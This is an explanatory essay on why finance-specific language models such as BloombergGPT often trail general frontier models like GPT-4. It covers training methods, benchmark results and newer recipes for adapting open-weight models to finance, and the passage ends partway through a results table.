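# Why finance-specific language models can trail general frontier models

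## What a finance-specific language model is and how one is made

A finance-specific language model is a large language model trained, or trained further, mainly for financial work. A large language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating that step, it can summarise a report, label a headline or answer a question. Financial versions date from 2019, when FinBERT adapted BERT, an early general language model, to financial news. Bloomberg, the data company, followed in 2023 with the much larger BloombergGPT. Banks, data vendors and universities have since built many more, and *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 of them.

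The argument for finance-specific models is that finance gives ordinary words technical meanings, so a model that has read more financial text should handle them better. Djagba and Younoussi Saley (2025) give "yield" and "derivative" as examples in *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications*. Yet general frontier models, the strongest general-purpose models of their time, have often matched or beaten the specialised ones on financial tests. How surprising that is depends on what the financial training consisted of and which models were compared.

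### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of setting these numbers. The model receives a passage from a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For example, the token after "net revenue rose by 15 per" is probably "cent". The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text.

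Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOPs. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) reports a model with 50.6 billion parameters, trained on 569 billion tokens with 2.36 × 10²³ operations, which took 512 graphics processors about 53 days. Developers choose the balance between parameters and tokens using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Post-training is everything after pre-training that shapes how a model answers. It usually takes far less compute than pre-training, and *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts it at under 1 per cent of total training compute.

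### The training routes

Each way of making a finance model uses a company's annual report differently. As an example, an invented manufacturer's report shows that revenue rose 15 per cent, from $4.0 billion to $4.6 billion.

The most expensive way is pre-training from scratch, in which the parameters start as random numbers. Bloomberg mixed 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, such as web pages, books and computer code, because it wanted a model that would also perform well on general tasks. Company filings made up only about 2 per cent of the mixture. The manufacturer's report would account for tens of thousands of tokens, and the model would train on it at most once, since Bloomberg stopped the run after about 80 per cent of a single pass through the data. This would make the model slightly better at predicting the text of annual reports, but not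 necessarily able to state the manufacturer's revenue.

In continued pre-training, the developer takes an existing base model, usually an open-weight one (whose parameters others can download), and resumes next-token prediction on financial text. Chen and colleagues describe this as the recent trend, but add that pre-training, whether continued or from scratch, typically involves more than 100 billion tokens and so stays mostly within industry laboratories. In *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*, Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026) of Nomura Research Institute filtered public web data for Japanese financial text and continued training two open-weight models on it, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b (the number in such names gives the parameters in billions). The model trains on the manufacturer's report as before, but it can already read English and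 work out a percentage, so the report mostly adds vocabulary, conventions and facts.

Training a model further on a narrow subject can make it lose some of its earlier abilities, which researchers call forgetting. FinPythia is a version of the general model Pythia with continued pre-training on finance. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) reports that FinPythia's error on unseen financial text fell sharply and then levelled off, while its error on general text rose a little.

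Supervised fine-tuning replaces running text with example questions and the answers the developer wants. Somebody turns the report into a question ("By what percentage did revenue grow?") and an answer (4.6 minus 4.0, divided by 4.0, is 15 per cent). Training then makes that answer more probable as a reply to that question. The quantity it minimises is the same as in pre-training, but it now counts only the tokens of the answer:

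loss = −Σ log p(answer token | question, earlier answer tokens)

A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain of every token of the wanted answer.

The number of examples varies widely. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, InvestLM used 1,335 instructions written by experts and CFGPT used about 1.5 million. Training time and cost vary as well. Fine-tuning on 1.44 million examples took Okochi and colleagues around 240 hours per model on one machine with eight processors. In *Data-centric FinGPT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated that BloombergGPT's training had cost $2.67 million, and that a light form of fine-tuning, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, could cost as little as $262. The weakness of the method is that a model learns only to imitate the behaviour in its examples.

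Reinforcement learning needs a way of scoring answers and no worked solution. The model writes several answers to the revenue question, a checker compares each final figure with 15 per cent, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Fin-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, went through a variant known as group relative policy optimisation, which rates each answer against the rest of its group:

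Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers reach 15 per cent and earn one point each, while the other six earn nothing. The average is 0.25, the two correct answers get a rating of about +1.73, and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every rating is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

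Reinforcement learning needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and whose answers a program can check. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, trained a separate classifier to pick out checkable questions. A program can check an answer about revenue growth, but not a judgment about whether a manufacturer was wise to buy a competitor, and much of an analyst's work consists of such judgments. Reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably take less compute than supervised fine-tuning, since the model has to write many answers to each question.

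Distillation trains a model on examples written by a stronger model, which saves paying experts to write them. The stronger model receives the manufacturer's revenue table and the question, and writes out the subtraction and the division. A filter discards the example if the result is not 15 per cent, and the smaller model trains on the examples that remain. For Fin-R1, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and another model screened it, which left 60,091 examples. Hayrapetyan and colleagues sent 40,000 questions based on finance textbooks to the general model Kimi K2.6 and kept the 32,000 replies that agreed with the reference answers.

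Developers combine these steps. Fin-R1 used distillation, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. The Nomura models had continued pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning on examples that a larger general model had written. A finance model built this way may therefore owe a lot to two general models, one that supplied its starting parameters and another that supplied its fine-tuning examples.

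### Leaving the weights alone

A firm can also adapt a general model without training it. The simplest method is prompting, which puts instructions, examples or the document into the model's input. Retrieval automates part of this by using a search system to find passages relevant to each question and add them to the input. A model given tools becomes an agent, a system that can call other programs and choose its own next step. The agents in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) have a calculator, web access and a search function for EDGAR, the public filings database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

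Retrieval would find the income statement in the manufacturer's report and give the model the two revenue figures. An agent could fetch the filing itself and pass the figures to the calculator. The answer is then based on the document, so a user can check it against the page. Next year's report needs only a new entry in the search index. A firm can still train a specialised model, and that model can also use retrieval.

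Some writers use "domain-specific AI" for all of these arrangements. *Context Matters* (2026), an explanatory post on a Northeastern University site, applies the term to a general model with a good prompt. Its claim that domain-specific AI outperforms foundation models could therefore be true even if general models beat specialised ones in every comparison.

### What the tests ask

*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a public leaderboard that sorts 42 financial datasets into seven categories, from information extraction to simulated trading decisions. Most comparisons between general and specialised models use a narrower set of tasks.

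The oldest task is headline sentiment, in which a model judges whether news is good, bad or neutral for the investor. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 job cuts, which sounds bad in general but can raise investors' confidence in the company. In entity extraction, a model picks out the people, places and organisations in a text. In a harder version, it must give stock tickers, so a sentence about Apple dropping Intel's chips should yield AAPL and INTC.

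Questions about tables in filings require the model to find figures and calculate with them. The standard datasets are FinQA and ConvFinQA, and the questions in ConvFinQA form a conversation. A strict comparison would mark 13.12% wrong if the reference answer were 13.1%, so the Fin-R1 evaluation used another language model to grade the answers.

Professional exam questions are a fourth kind of task. A typical question is roughly how far the price of a bond with a duration of 7 falls if yields rise by one percentage point. The answer is about 7 per cent. The questions usually come from the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme for investment professionals. In *RealFin* (2026), Fin-R1 correctly answered 83.65 per cent of CFA questions in English and 73.14 per cent of questions from the Chinese accountancy exam.

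Tests of multi-step analyst work are the newest and hardest. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 220 research requests. One asks the agent to identify a newly announced partner of Nike and then work out that partner's revenue exposure from several companies' filings. Experts broke each request into yes-or-no criteria, 52.5 on average, and three language models vote on whether a report meets each one. The best system met 56.0 per cent of the criteria, and the best general model in an open-source set-up, Claude Fable 5, met 49.2 per cent. Samaya AI owns the best system and also wrote the test, which is a reason for some caution about the margin. Zhang and colleagues also consider data extraction from filings largely saturated, meaning that recent models do it so well that it hardly separates them.

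Accuracy and F1 recur in the results. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of the items a model picks out that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that it picks out. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by picking out everything or almost nothing.

### Same size, or strongest available

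A finance model's score can be judged against two quite different baselines, and much of the disagreement about specialised models comes from confusing them.

Researchers can compare a finance-specific model with a general model of the same size, ideally its own base model, to measure what the financial training added. They can also compare it with the strongest general model available, which is closer to the choice a bank faces, although the bank will also care about price and whether its data leave its own systems. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, Fin-R1 averaged 75.2 over five financial test sets, almost ten points above the 65.6 of its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger and was the source of Fin-R1's training examples, averaged 78.2. Fin-R1 beat it on FinQA and ConvFinQA but lost on the other three sets.

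BloombergGPT's financial results come from a comparison with three open models of 20, 66 and 176 billion parameters, which Bloomberg picked partly because it could get access to them. Allowing for the loose match in sizes, this is decent evidence on how finance-specific models compare with general models of the same size, but almost no evidence on how they compare with frontier models. Lin and colleagues blur the two comparisons when they write that BloombergGPT "proved that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks".

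Even among models of the same size, only a comparison between a finance model and its base model shows the effect of financial training on its own. A group average also reflects other differences between the models in each group. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested how well models predict stock returns from company disclosures. The finance models as a group did slightly better than the general ones on one of two return horizons, but on that horizon the finance model Fino1-14B trailed Qwen2.5-14B, a general model of the same size, under all five versions of the input.

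## The case for general frontier models, and the BloombergGPT comparison

People who expect general models to win usually compare finance models with the strongest model available, not with models of the same size. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, made the case with BloombergGPT. He wrote on LinkedIn that its launch led a number of firms to decide to train models on their own data. GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023, then beat BloombergGPT on almost all finance tasks without any special financial training. Mollick saw a pattern in which "the smartest generalist frontier models beat specialized models in specialized topics", and he warned firms that "Your special proprietary data may be less useful than you think". Klinger (2024), in *BloombergGPT, Fine Tuning & Moat building*, quoted a shorter version of the remark in March 2024: "Hard to beat the frontier models."

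In *Scaling*, an essay published that September in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick argued that GPT-4 did better because it was a much bigger model. Outside estimates put its training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a hundred times BloombergGPT's. Mollick wrote that a model so much larger is "generally better than small models at everything". The essay also cites an experiment in which translators used models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, the translators finished 12.3 per cent faster, earned 16.1 per cent more per minute and got grades 0.18 standard deviations higher.

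The case for general frontier models is strongest if most of the skills that financial work needs are not specific to finance. To work out revenue growth from an annual report, a model has to find the right row of a table, keep track of which year the question means, subtract and divide. It can learn all of this from textbooks, code and web pages. A lab that improves a general model's arithmetic or reading therefore improves its work in law and medicine as well as finance, and the developer of a finance model has to match those gains and also add financial knowledge.

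### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Four years before BloombergGPT, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computing gets exponentially cheaper, he argued, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, the obvious way to do better is to build in what people already know about the subject. Doing so helps in the short term and is satisfying, but the gains level off while more compute becomes available to methods that can use it.

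Sutton's examples come from games, speech and vision. Most chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features, such as edge detectors, with deep neural networks.

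Sutton did not discuss finance, and the analogy is loose. The losing chess programs contained knowledge that people had written into them, whereas BloombergGPT learned by next-token prediction, as general models do. Bloomberg's staff contributed mainly the choice of text, which is a much weaker way of building in human knowledge. Sutton's point about compute still applies, however. Financial text is limited, so a developer who insists on a largely financial training set will have more compute than suitable data much sooner than one who accepts text on any subject.

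Sutton is also unsure that language models are an example of the lesson. Patel, in the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), noted that people have used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that such models do exploit massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and predicted that systems able to learn from experience could overtake them. On this account, GPT-4 and BloombergGPT both depend on human knowledge, to different degrees. I think it is fair to cite the essay's argument about compute against finance models, but doing so leaves out Sutton's opinion of GPT-4.

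### What Bloomberg built

Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg pointed to small models trained only on scientific or medical text that had beaten larger general models in those fields, and concluded that "general models cannot replace them". Most of Bloomberg's applications were financial but varied enough to need general ability too, so the researchers trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of financial and general text. Gideon Mann, who led Bloomberg's machine-learning product and research team, explained the approach in a remark reprinted in Alpha Architect's *Where Large Language Models and Finance Meet*. He said that a model's quality "comes down to the data you put into them", and that Bloomberg had spent four decades collecting financial documents.

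Bloomberg drew the 569 billion training tokens of its 50.6-billion-parameter model from the following collection.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Financial web pages | 298 | 42.0% |
| News, excluding Bloomberg's own articles | 38 | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14 | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 9 | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news, opinion and analysis | 5 | 0.7% |
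| **All financial text** | **363** | **51.3%** |
| General text (web pages, books, code, Wikipedia) | 345 | 48.7% |

More than four-fifths of the financial half was therefore web text, from sites Bloomberg had judged financially relevant, so Mollick's description of a model "drawing on all of Bloomberg's data" is misleading. Sanchit Garg, replying to the post, pointed to the 0.7 per cent and concluded that the other 99.3 per cent was generally available public data. That overstates the public share, because Bloomberg had to buy some of the news, and some of the documents were private ones available through the Bloomberg Terminal, its subscription data service. Still, the amount of text that only Bloomberg could have supplied was small. BloombergGPT is a reasonable test of training on a great deal of financial web text, but a poor test of what a firm's private data are worth, which is what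 Mollick used it to assess.

Bloomberg's choice to split the training data evenly between financial and general text limited how much data it could use. Its budget was 1.3 million processor hours. Under the scaling laws of the time, the best use of that budget was a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on at least 1.1 trillion tokens. The company had about 700 billion tokens. It could have added more general text, but it had no more financial text, and at 1.1 trillion tokens the financial share would have fallen to about a third. Wu and colleagues did not want it to fall below half, so they accepted the smaller collection and chose the largest model they could train on it while keeping roughly 30 per cent of the compute in reserve for failures and restarts. They stopped the run early because the model's error on held-out text was no longer improving.

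So Bloomberg gave up some breadth to keep the model focused on finance. The paper doesn't show whether that was the right decision, because Wu and colleagues report no comparison model trained with the same compute on general text alone. They credit BloombergGPT's results to three things, in order of importance: the curated data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens, here with every number split into single digits) and an up-to-date architecture. They did not test the three separately, so the order is a judgment.

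### Results against the models of its day

Bloomberg compared BloombergGPT with three open models, which were, from smallest to largest, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tests. Its F1 on FiQA, which asks for the sentiment towards a particular company or topic, was 75.1, against 53.1 for the best of the other models. It answered 43.4 per cent of the ConvFinQA questions correctly, against 36.3 per cent. The margins were much smaller on gold-market headlines (82.2 against 79.4) and on Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news (51.1 against 50.3). In entity extraction it finished slightly behind GPT-NeoX. BLOOM had more than three times as many parameters as BloombergGPT and had used more than twice the compute, but it scored lower on all five tests, though only about a third of its training data was in English.

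The largest wins came on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, which its financial experts and consultants labeled. Each model got five worked examples before classifying a new text.

| Internal sentiment test | BloombergGPT (F1) | Best rival (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Company news | 79.6 | 21.0 |
| Social media posts about companies | 72.4 | 71.4 |
| Transcripts of company press conferences | 65.1 | 37.6 |
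| News on environmental and social policies | 46.1 | 31.4 |
| News about countries | 49.1 | 17.4 |

Some of these gaps are suspiciously wide. Guessing at random among three labels gives an F1 of about 33 or more, but the three rivals scored between 14 and 21 on company news. A program that always gave the same label would score in that range if the label were right about a third of the time. The rivals most likely never picked up how Bloomberg wanted the labels used, since a general model of that size could surely tell good company news from bad more often than chance. BloombergGPT clearly did better at the task as Bloomberg set it, but a 59-point lead over models that were hardly doing the task is weak evidence that it understands finance better. The test texts, without their labels, were probably also in BloombergGPT's training data, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, though they add that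 some may have been in the rivals' data too.

The internal entity tests are more believable evidence of what the financial text contributed. When the models only had to mark people, places and organisations, BLOOM averaged an F1 of 64.8 and BloombergGPT 62.6. When they had to give the stock ticker of each company in the text, BloombergGPT averaged 64.8, the best rival, OPT, 58.8, and BLOOM 45.4. Matching a company to its ticker takes knowledge about companies that finding its name does not, and a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of financial text should have more of that knowledge. BloombergGPT came first on the ticker task for every source except social media, where people often write the ticker itself, so the knowledge isn't needed.

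Wu and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted financial documents written after BloombergGPT's training data ended. BloombergGPT did best on every type of document. Its lead was greatest on company filings, which they believe were missing from the general training sets because filings are usually PDFs. They also demonstrated other uses without scoring them systematically. In one, after seeing three examples, BloombergGPT could turn a request such as "Tesla price" into a valid command in the Bloomberg Query Language, which customers use to retrieve data.

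The BloombergGPT paper already showed the model trailing GPT-3, OpenAI's general model from 2020, on some general tests. GPT-3 had been trained with 1.8 times as much compute. Its published scores were higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, by 43.9 to 39.2, and on reading comprehension by 67.0 to 61.2. GPT-3 was the closest thing to a frontier model in the paper, but Bloomberg lacked access to it and so did not run it on any of the financial tests, which mattered most to the company.

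### GPT-4 on the public tests

A few months later, a team from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan's AI research group made the missing comparison in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They tested the July 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight public datasets, five of which Bloomberg had also used. Bloomberg had kept BloombergGPT private for fear that others could extract its training documents from the weights, so the team could not run it and copied its scores from the Bloomberg paper. They also included small models that they or other researchers had trained on labelled examples of one task. The table gives each general model's best result with any style of prompt.

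| Test | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFinQA, calculation in conversation (accuracy) | 43.4 | 59.9 | **76.5** | 61.2 |
| FiQA, sentiment (F1) | 75.1 | 78.3 | **88.1** | 87.1 |
| Financial PhraseBank, sentiment (F1) | 51 | 79 | **86** | 84 |
| Gold headlines, classification (F1) | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | **95.4** |
| Entity extraction (F1) | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | **82.7** |
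| FinQA, single calculation questions (accuracy) | not run | 63.9 | **78.0** | 68.9 |
| Sentiment of stock tweets (F1) | not run | 70.1 | **72.1** | 72.0 |
| Relations between entities in filings (F1) | not run | 29.5 | 46.9 | **56.3** |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests they shared, which is what Mollick meant by "almost all". On ConvFinQA, GPT-4 led by 33 points. BloombergGPT scored 43.4 per cent on that test, slightly below untrained people (46.9 per cent) and far below finance professionals (89.4 per cent).

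The comparison between ChatGPT and GPT-4 supports Mollick's side at least as well, because it bears on the claim that a new general model improves everywhere at once. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT on all eight datasets, though by only two points on tweets. Li and colleagues describe some of the mistakes behind ChatGPT's lower scores. In one ConvFinQA conversation, it had the right figures but added $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million to get $3,672 million, which is $1 billion too much. It also lost track of what "that" referred to when a question pointed back to an earlier one, a problem GPT-4 had much less often. These were mistakes in arithmetic and in following a conversation, rather than in financial knowledge. OpenAI improved both skills for general reasons, and scores on a finance test rose as a result.

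Li and colleagues write that both general models did better than BloombergGPT on financial tasks, but by their own figures the older one, ChatGPT, lost to it on headlines and entity extraction. ChatGPT also lost to OPT on headlines. In 2023, the advantage over BloombergGPT depended on using the best general model, not just a well-known one.

Prompting mattered too. When Li and colleagues just put the FinQA question after the document, GPT-4 scored 68.8 per cent, the same as FinQANet, a small model built for that dataset. Adding three worked examples raised GPT-4's score by less than a point, but asking it to write out its reasoning and evidence before the answer raised the score to 78.0 per cent. The same request improved ChatGPT's score even more, by 15 points over plain questions.

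The last column of the table shows that general models do not always win. A version of BERT trained on labelled headlines beat GPT-4 by more than nine points. LUKE, another small model, had a similar lead at classifying the relationship between two entities in a filing as one of 22 types. A conditional random field, a statistical method for labelling sequences that is much older than large language models, did best on entity extraction. It led GPT-4 by 26 points after training on loan agreements similar to those in the test. After training on general text instead, it scored only 17.2, while GPT-4 scored 36.1 with no examples. Such models are cheap and accurate, but their accuracy can fall sharply when the documents differ from their training data.

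Li and colleagues therefore recommend general models for the relatively simple tasks but still favour fine-tuning for structured ones, where the output has to follow a fixed scheme of labels. They argue that OpenAI's post-training, which rewards answers that people like, helps with question answering but wasn't designed for labelling. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the headline result well, because a yes or no answer to a question about a headline is a simple output. Familiarity with the annotators' conventions probably matters more. Whether a headline "talks about price in the future" depends partly on how the annotators chose to use the phrase, and a model learns that much better from thousands of labelled examples than from five.

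### Why GPT-4 won

GPT-4 and BloombergGPT differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show whether broad training beats financial training.

Mollick's explanation is size, which Li and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively. The hundredfold gap in compute is based on outside estimates, since OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4. Size alone does not explain every result in the table, though, because BLOOM was also much larger than BloombergGPT and lost to it on all five tests.

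The training data also differed in breadth. GPT-4 was not trained specifically for finance, but it may have trained on a lot of financial text, along with far more text of other kinds than BloombergGPT did. BloombergGPT trained on roughly 290 billion tokens of financial text. If GPT-4's training set had been 10 trillion tokens (a figure chosen only for illustration), less than 3 per cent of it would have had to be financial to match that. Most of Bloomberg's financial text came from the web, so GPT-4 may well have trained on much of the same material.

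I think post-training is the most underrated difference between GPT-4 and BloombergGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, while BloombergGPT only continued text, and Wu and colleagues listed fine-tuning it as future work. Scores on Financial PhraseBank show how much this could matter. BloombergGPT and its three rivals all scored between 45 and 51, regardless of size or training text. FinBERT, a far smaller model, scored 84 after training on labelled sentences, so the task evidently doesn't need a huge model, only one that has learned what the labels mean. ChatGPT, which had post-training, scored 79. Some of GPT-4's 35-point lead on this task therefore probably comes from following instructions better, and Bloomberg might have narrowed that gap with post-training at a small fraction of the cost of the original run.

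The two teams also prompted their models differently. To keep its comparison fair, Bloomberg gave every model the same prompt, with no task description or request for reasoning. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 what to do and which answers to choose from. BloombergGPT's scores are best read as a lower limit on what it could have achieved with similar instructions.

Nor were the tests quite the same, and the differences do not all favour GPT-4:

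- For gold headlines, Bloomberg averaged over nine yes-or-no questions. The copy of the dataset that Li and colleagues had contained only six. A lead of 3.8 points on different sets of questions tells us almost nothing.
- For FiQA, each team made its own split between training and test examples. Li and colleagues tested on 223 items, few enough for chance to move a score by two or three points, but GPT-4's lead was 13.
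- For entity extraction, the test had only 98 samples, so BloombergGPT's four-point win is as uncertain as GPT-4's on headlines.
- For ConvFinQA, Bloomberg put the correct answers to earlier questions into the conversation before asking the next one. Li and colleagues put in GPT-4's own answers, mistakes included. GPT-4 had the harder version and still won by 33 points.

Any public test may also have been in a model's training data. FiQA and Financial PhraseBank had been available for years when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included their test sentences.

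Even so, I would not expect the result to reverse. The ConvFinQA gap is too large for differences in wording to explain, and the change in set-up there worked against GPT-4. The causes of GPT-4's lead hardly mattered to a bank choosing a model in the summer of 2023, because GPT-4 combined size, breadth and post-training, and BloombergGPT was not for sale. They do matter to a bank deciding whether to train a finance model at all. It has little hope of competing if GPT-4 led because of its size, but if the reason was post-training, the bank could start from a good open-weight model and do the financial training itself.

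The comparison also leaves out the work Bloomberg built the model for, so "almost all finance tasks" means four out of five public ones. Nobody has published GPT-4's results on the twelve internal datasets, which Wu and colleagues considered the closest to real use, or on the ticker task that used seven of them. My guess is that GPT-4 would have overtaken BloombergGPT on internal sentiment, because it did so on FiQA, a similar public task, and because much of BloombergGPT's original lead came from rival models misinterpreting the labels. Results on tickers and Bloomberg's query language are harder to predict. Both tasks depend on specific facts, and the second also depends on the rules of a company's own product. But a firm could put those rules into GPT-4's prompt or let it look up tickers in a database, which would shrink the advantage of having trained on them.

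### General models in quantitative research

Newer support for general models comes from quants, the mathematicians and programmers who build pricing models and trading strategies. In January 2026, Mark Higgins, a former co-head of quantitative research at JP Morgan, set out to solve an options-pricing problem that had bothered him for much of his career: how the link between currency prices and their volatility departs from the usual models. He solved it with a combination of two large language models, according to WatersTechnology's *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (2026). The article attributes such results to models having become much better at mathematics, the sort of general skill that Mollick's argument relies on.

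Other trade press reports point the same way. FX Markets, which carried the same article, also advertised a piece on how quants use Anthropic's general model Claude, saying that such tools multiply productivity but take skill to use. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes the case for agents that analyse investments, risks and portfolio choices at scale. These reports describe what experts find useful, and they have no control group. Higgins's experience is good evidence that general models can now contribute to specialist financial research, at least when a specialist of his standing judges the answer. It doesn't show whether an equally strong finance model would have done better, though a small one would probably have struggled with the mathematics.

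Horvath and Cesa (2026) argue in *From Navier-Stokes to manuscripts by the kilo* that AI now produces quantitative results in bulk, and that finance needs trusted ways to judge where those results came from, whether they are reliable and whether they matter.

Forecasting results are hard to interpret. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that ChatGPT had correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, its best result so far, and quoted the view that the models tend to improve with each release. The figure needs a baseline before it can support the case for general models. If two-thirds of estimates rose that quarter, a program that always answered "up" would have done about as well. Testing the same model on earlier quarters would give a longer record but introduce look-ahead bias, because a model released in 2026 has already trained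 on text describing what happened in those quarters.

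## The case for adapting a smaller model to finance

BloombergGPT's losses to GPT-4 are evidence mainly against pre-training a finance model from scratch. A firm can instead start from an open-weight base model, whose developer has already paid for its general reading, arithmetic and coding ability, and spend money only on the financial training. This answers much of Mollick's objection, because the firm gets the general progress built into the base model for free and can switch to a better base later. The approach is worthwhile only if the financial training improves the base model enough to justify its cost.

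### FinPythia

A team at Amazon tried this in 2023 with FinPythia. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* describes how they took two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained them further on 23.9 billion tokens of financial news and SEC filings, about 8 per cent as much text as in Pythia's original training. The larger model took 18 days on a single rented machine, a tiny fraction of the computing that BloombergGPT needed.

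The larger FinPythia model averaged an F1 of 54.8 on four financial tasks, compared with 50.6 for its base model. It gained about ten points on headlines, nine on the Financial PhraseBank sentiment test and seven on entity extraction, but lost eight on FiQA, another sentiment test. The smaller FinPythia gained just over one point on average. Training on financial text raised both models' average scores but did not make them reliably better at judging financial sentiment.

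The team's methods for choosing training text are probably more useful now than the model. They got better results from a well-chosen tenth of the financial text than from all of it. One method picked documents similar to the text of the target tasks. Another picked documents that a tiny version of Pythia predicted poorly, on the theory that these contained something new, along with documents with a varied mix of parts of speech.

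### Four newer recipes

Recent projects start from much stronger open models, most of which can already follow instructions. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce tested each training stage separately and built a model called Llama-Fin, as described in *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) describes five models of different sizes that the French company Dragon LLM adapted. Okochi and colleagues built the Japanese models at Nomura Research Institute. The British company Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, describes its own family of models in a post titled *Building FinLLM-M*.

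| Project | Base models | Training data | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | About 8 billion tokens of text and 3 million prompts, both mixing finance with general material, plus 32,000 prompts from CFA study material | Text and instructions together, then preference alignment |
| Caillaut and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 3 8B and 32B, Gemma 3 12B | 2 million samples: 54% finance, 20% translation, 16% general, 8% answering from retrieved documents, 2% maths, code and reasoning | Text and instructions together |
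| Okochi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, gpt-oss-20b | Japanese financial web text, then 9.5 billion tokens of synthetic examples | Continued pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning |
| Aveni | Unnamed models of 3, 8, 14 and 24 billion parameters | 16 billion tokens, 40% finance and 60% general, then 425,000 instruction examples | Continued pre-training with some instructions mixed in, then supervised fine-tuning |

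Other developers have adapted open models with reasoning as the main aim, among them Fin-R1, Alibaba Cloud's DianJin-R1 and Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash-Fin.

### Why the stages have to overlap

When Ke and colleagues applied ordinary continued pre-training to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, it stopped following instructions because running text contains few examples of a request followed by a helpful answer. Its score on MT-Bench, a test in which another language model marks two-turn conversations out of ten, fell from 7.89 to about 1. This happened whether the new text was financial, general or a mixture, and none of the resulting models beat the original on the tasks they compared.

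Supervised fine-tuning on instruction examples did far less damage, but it mostly improved tasks that resembled the examples. To solve this, the team cut the amount of text to match the instruction examples and shuffled the two into one training run. The text supplies financial concepts, and the examples keep the model responding to instructions. This worked better than training on one and then the other, on both general and financial tasks.

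Getting the full benefit of financial text also required training all of the model's parameters. Training only a small add-on is cheaper, and it did as well as full training when the data were instruction examples alone, but it did clearly worse when the data also included financial text. A firm that trains only an add-on may therefore miss much of the text's benefit.

The last stage, preference alignment, trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Some pairs were complete solutions, one right and one wrong. For others, a second model found the first mistake in a solution and wrote a corrected step. Suppose a solution to the revenue question about the invented manufacturer divides the $0.6 billion increase by 4.6 instead of 4.0. The training input would be the question and the correct work up to that point, the preferred continuation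 would divide by 4.0, and the rejected one would divide by 4.6. This pair identifies the step that went wrong, which a mark for the final answer cannot do.

The table compares Llama-Fin with its base model and with GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024. The first four tests resemble tasks in the training data, but the test items were new.

| Test | Llama 3 8B (base) | Llama-Fin 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
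| Financial PhraseBank, sentiment | 73.1 | **91.1** | 82.2 |
| FiQA, sentiment | 77.9 | **95.3** | 68.5 |
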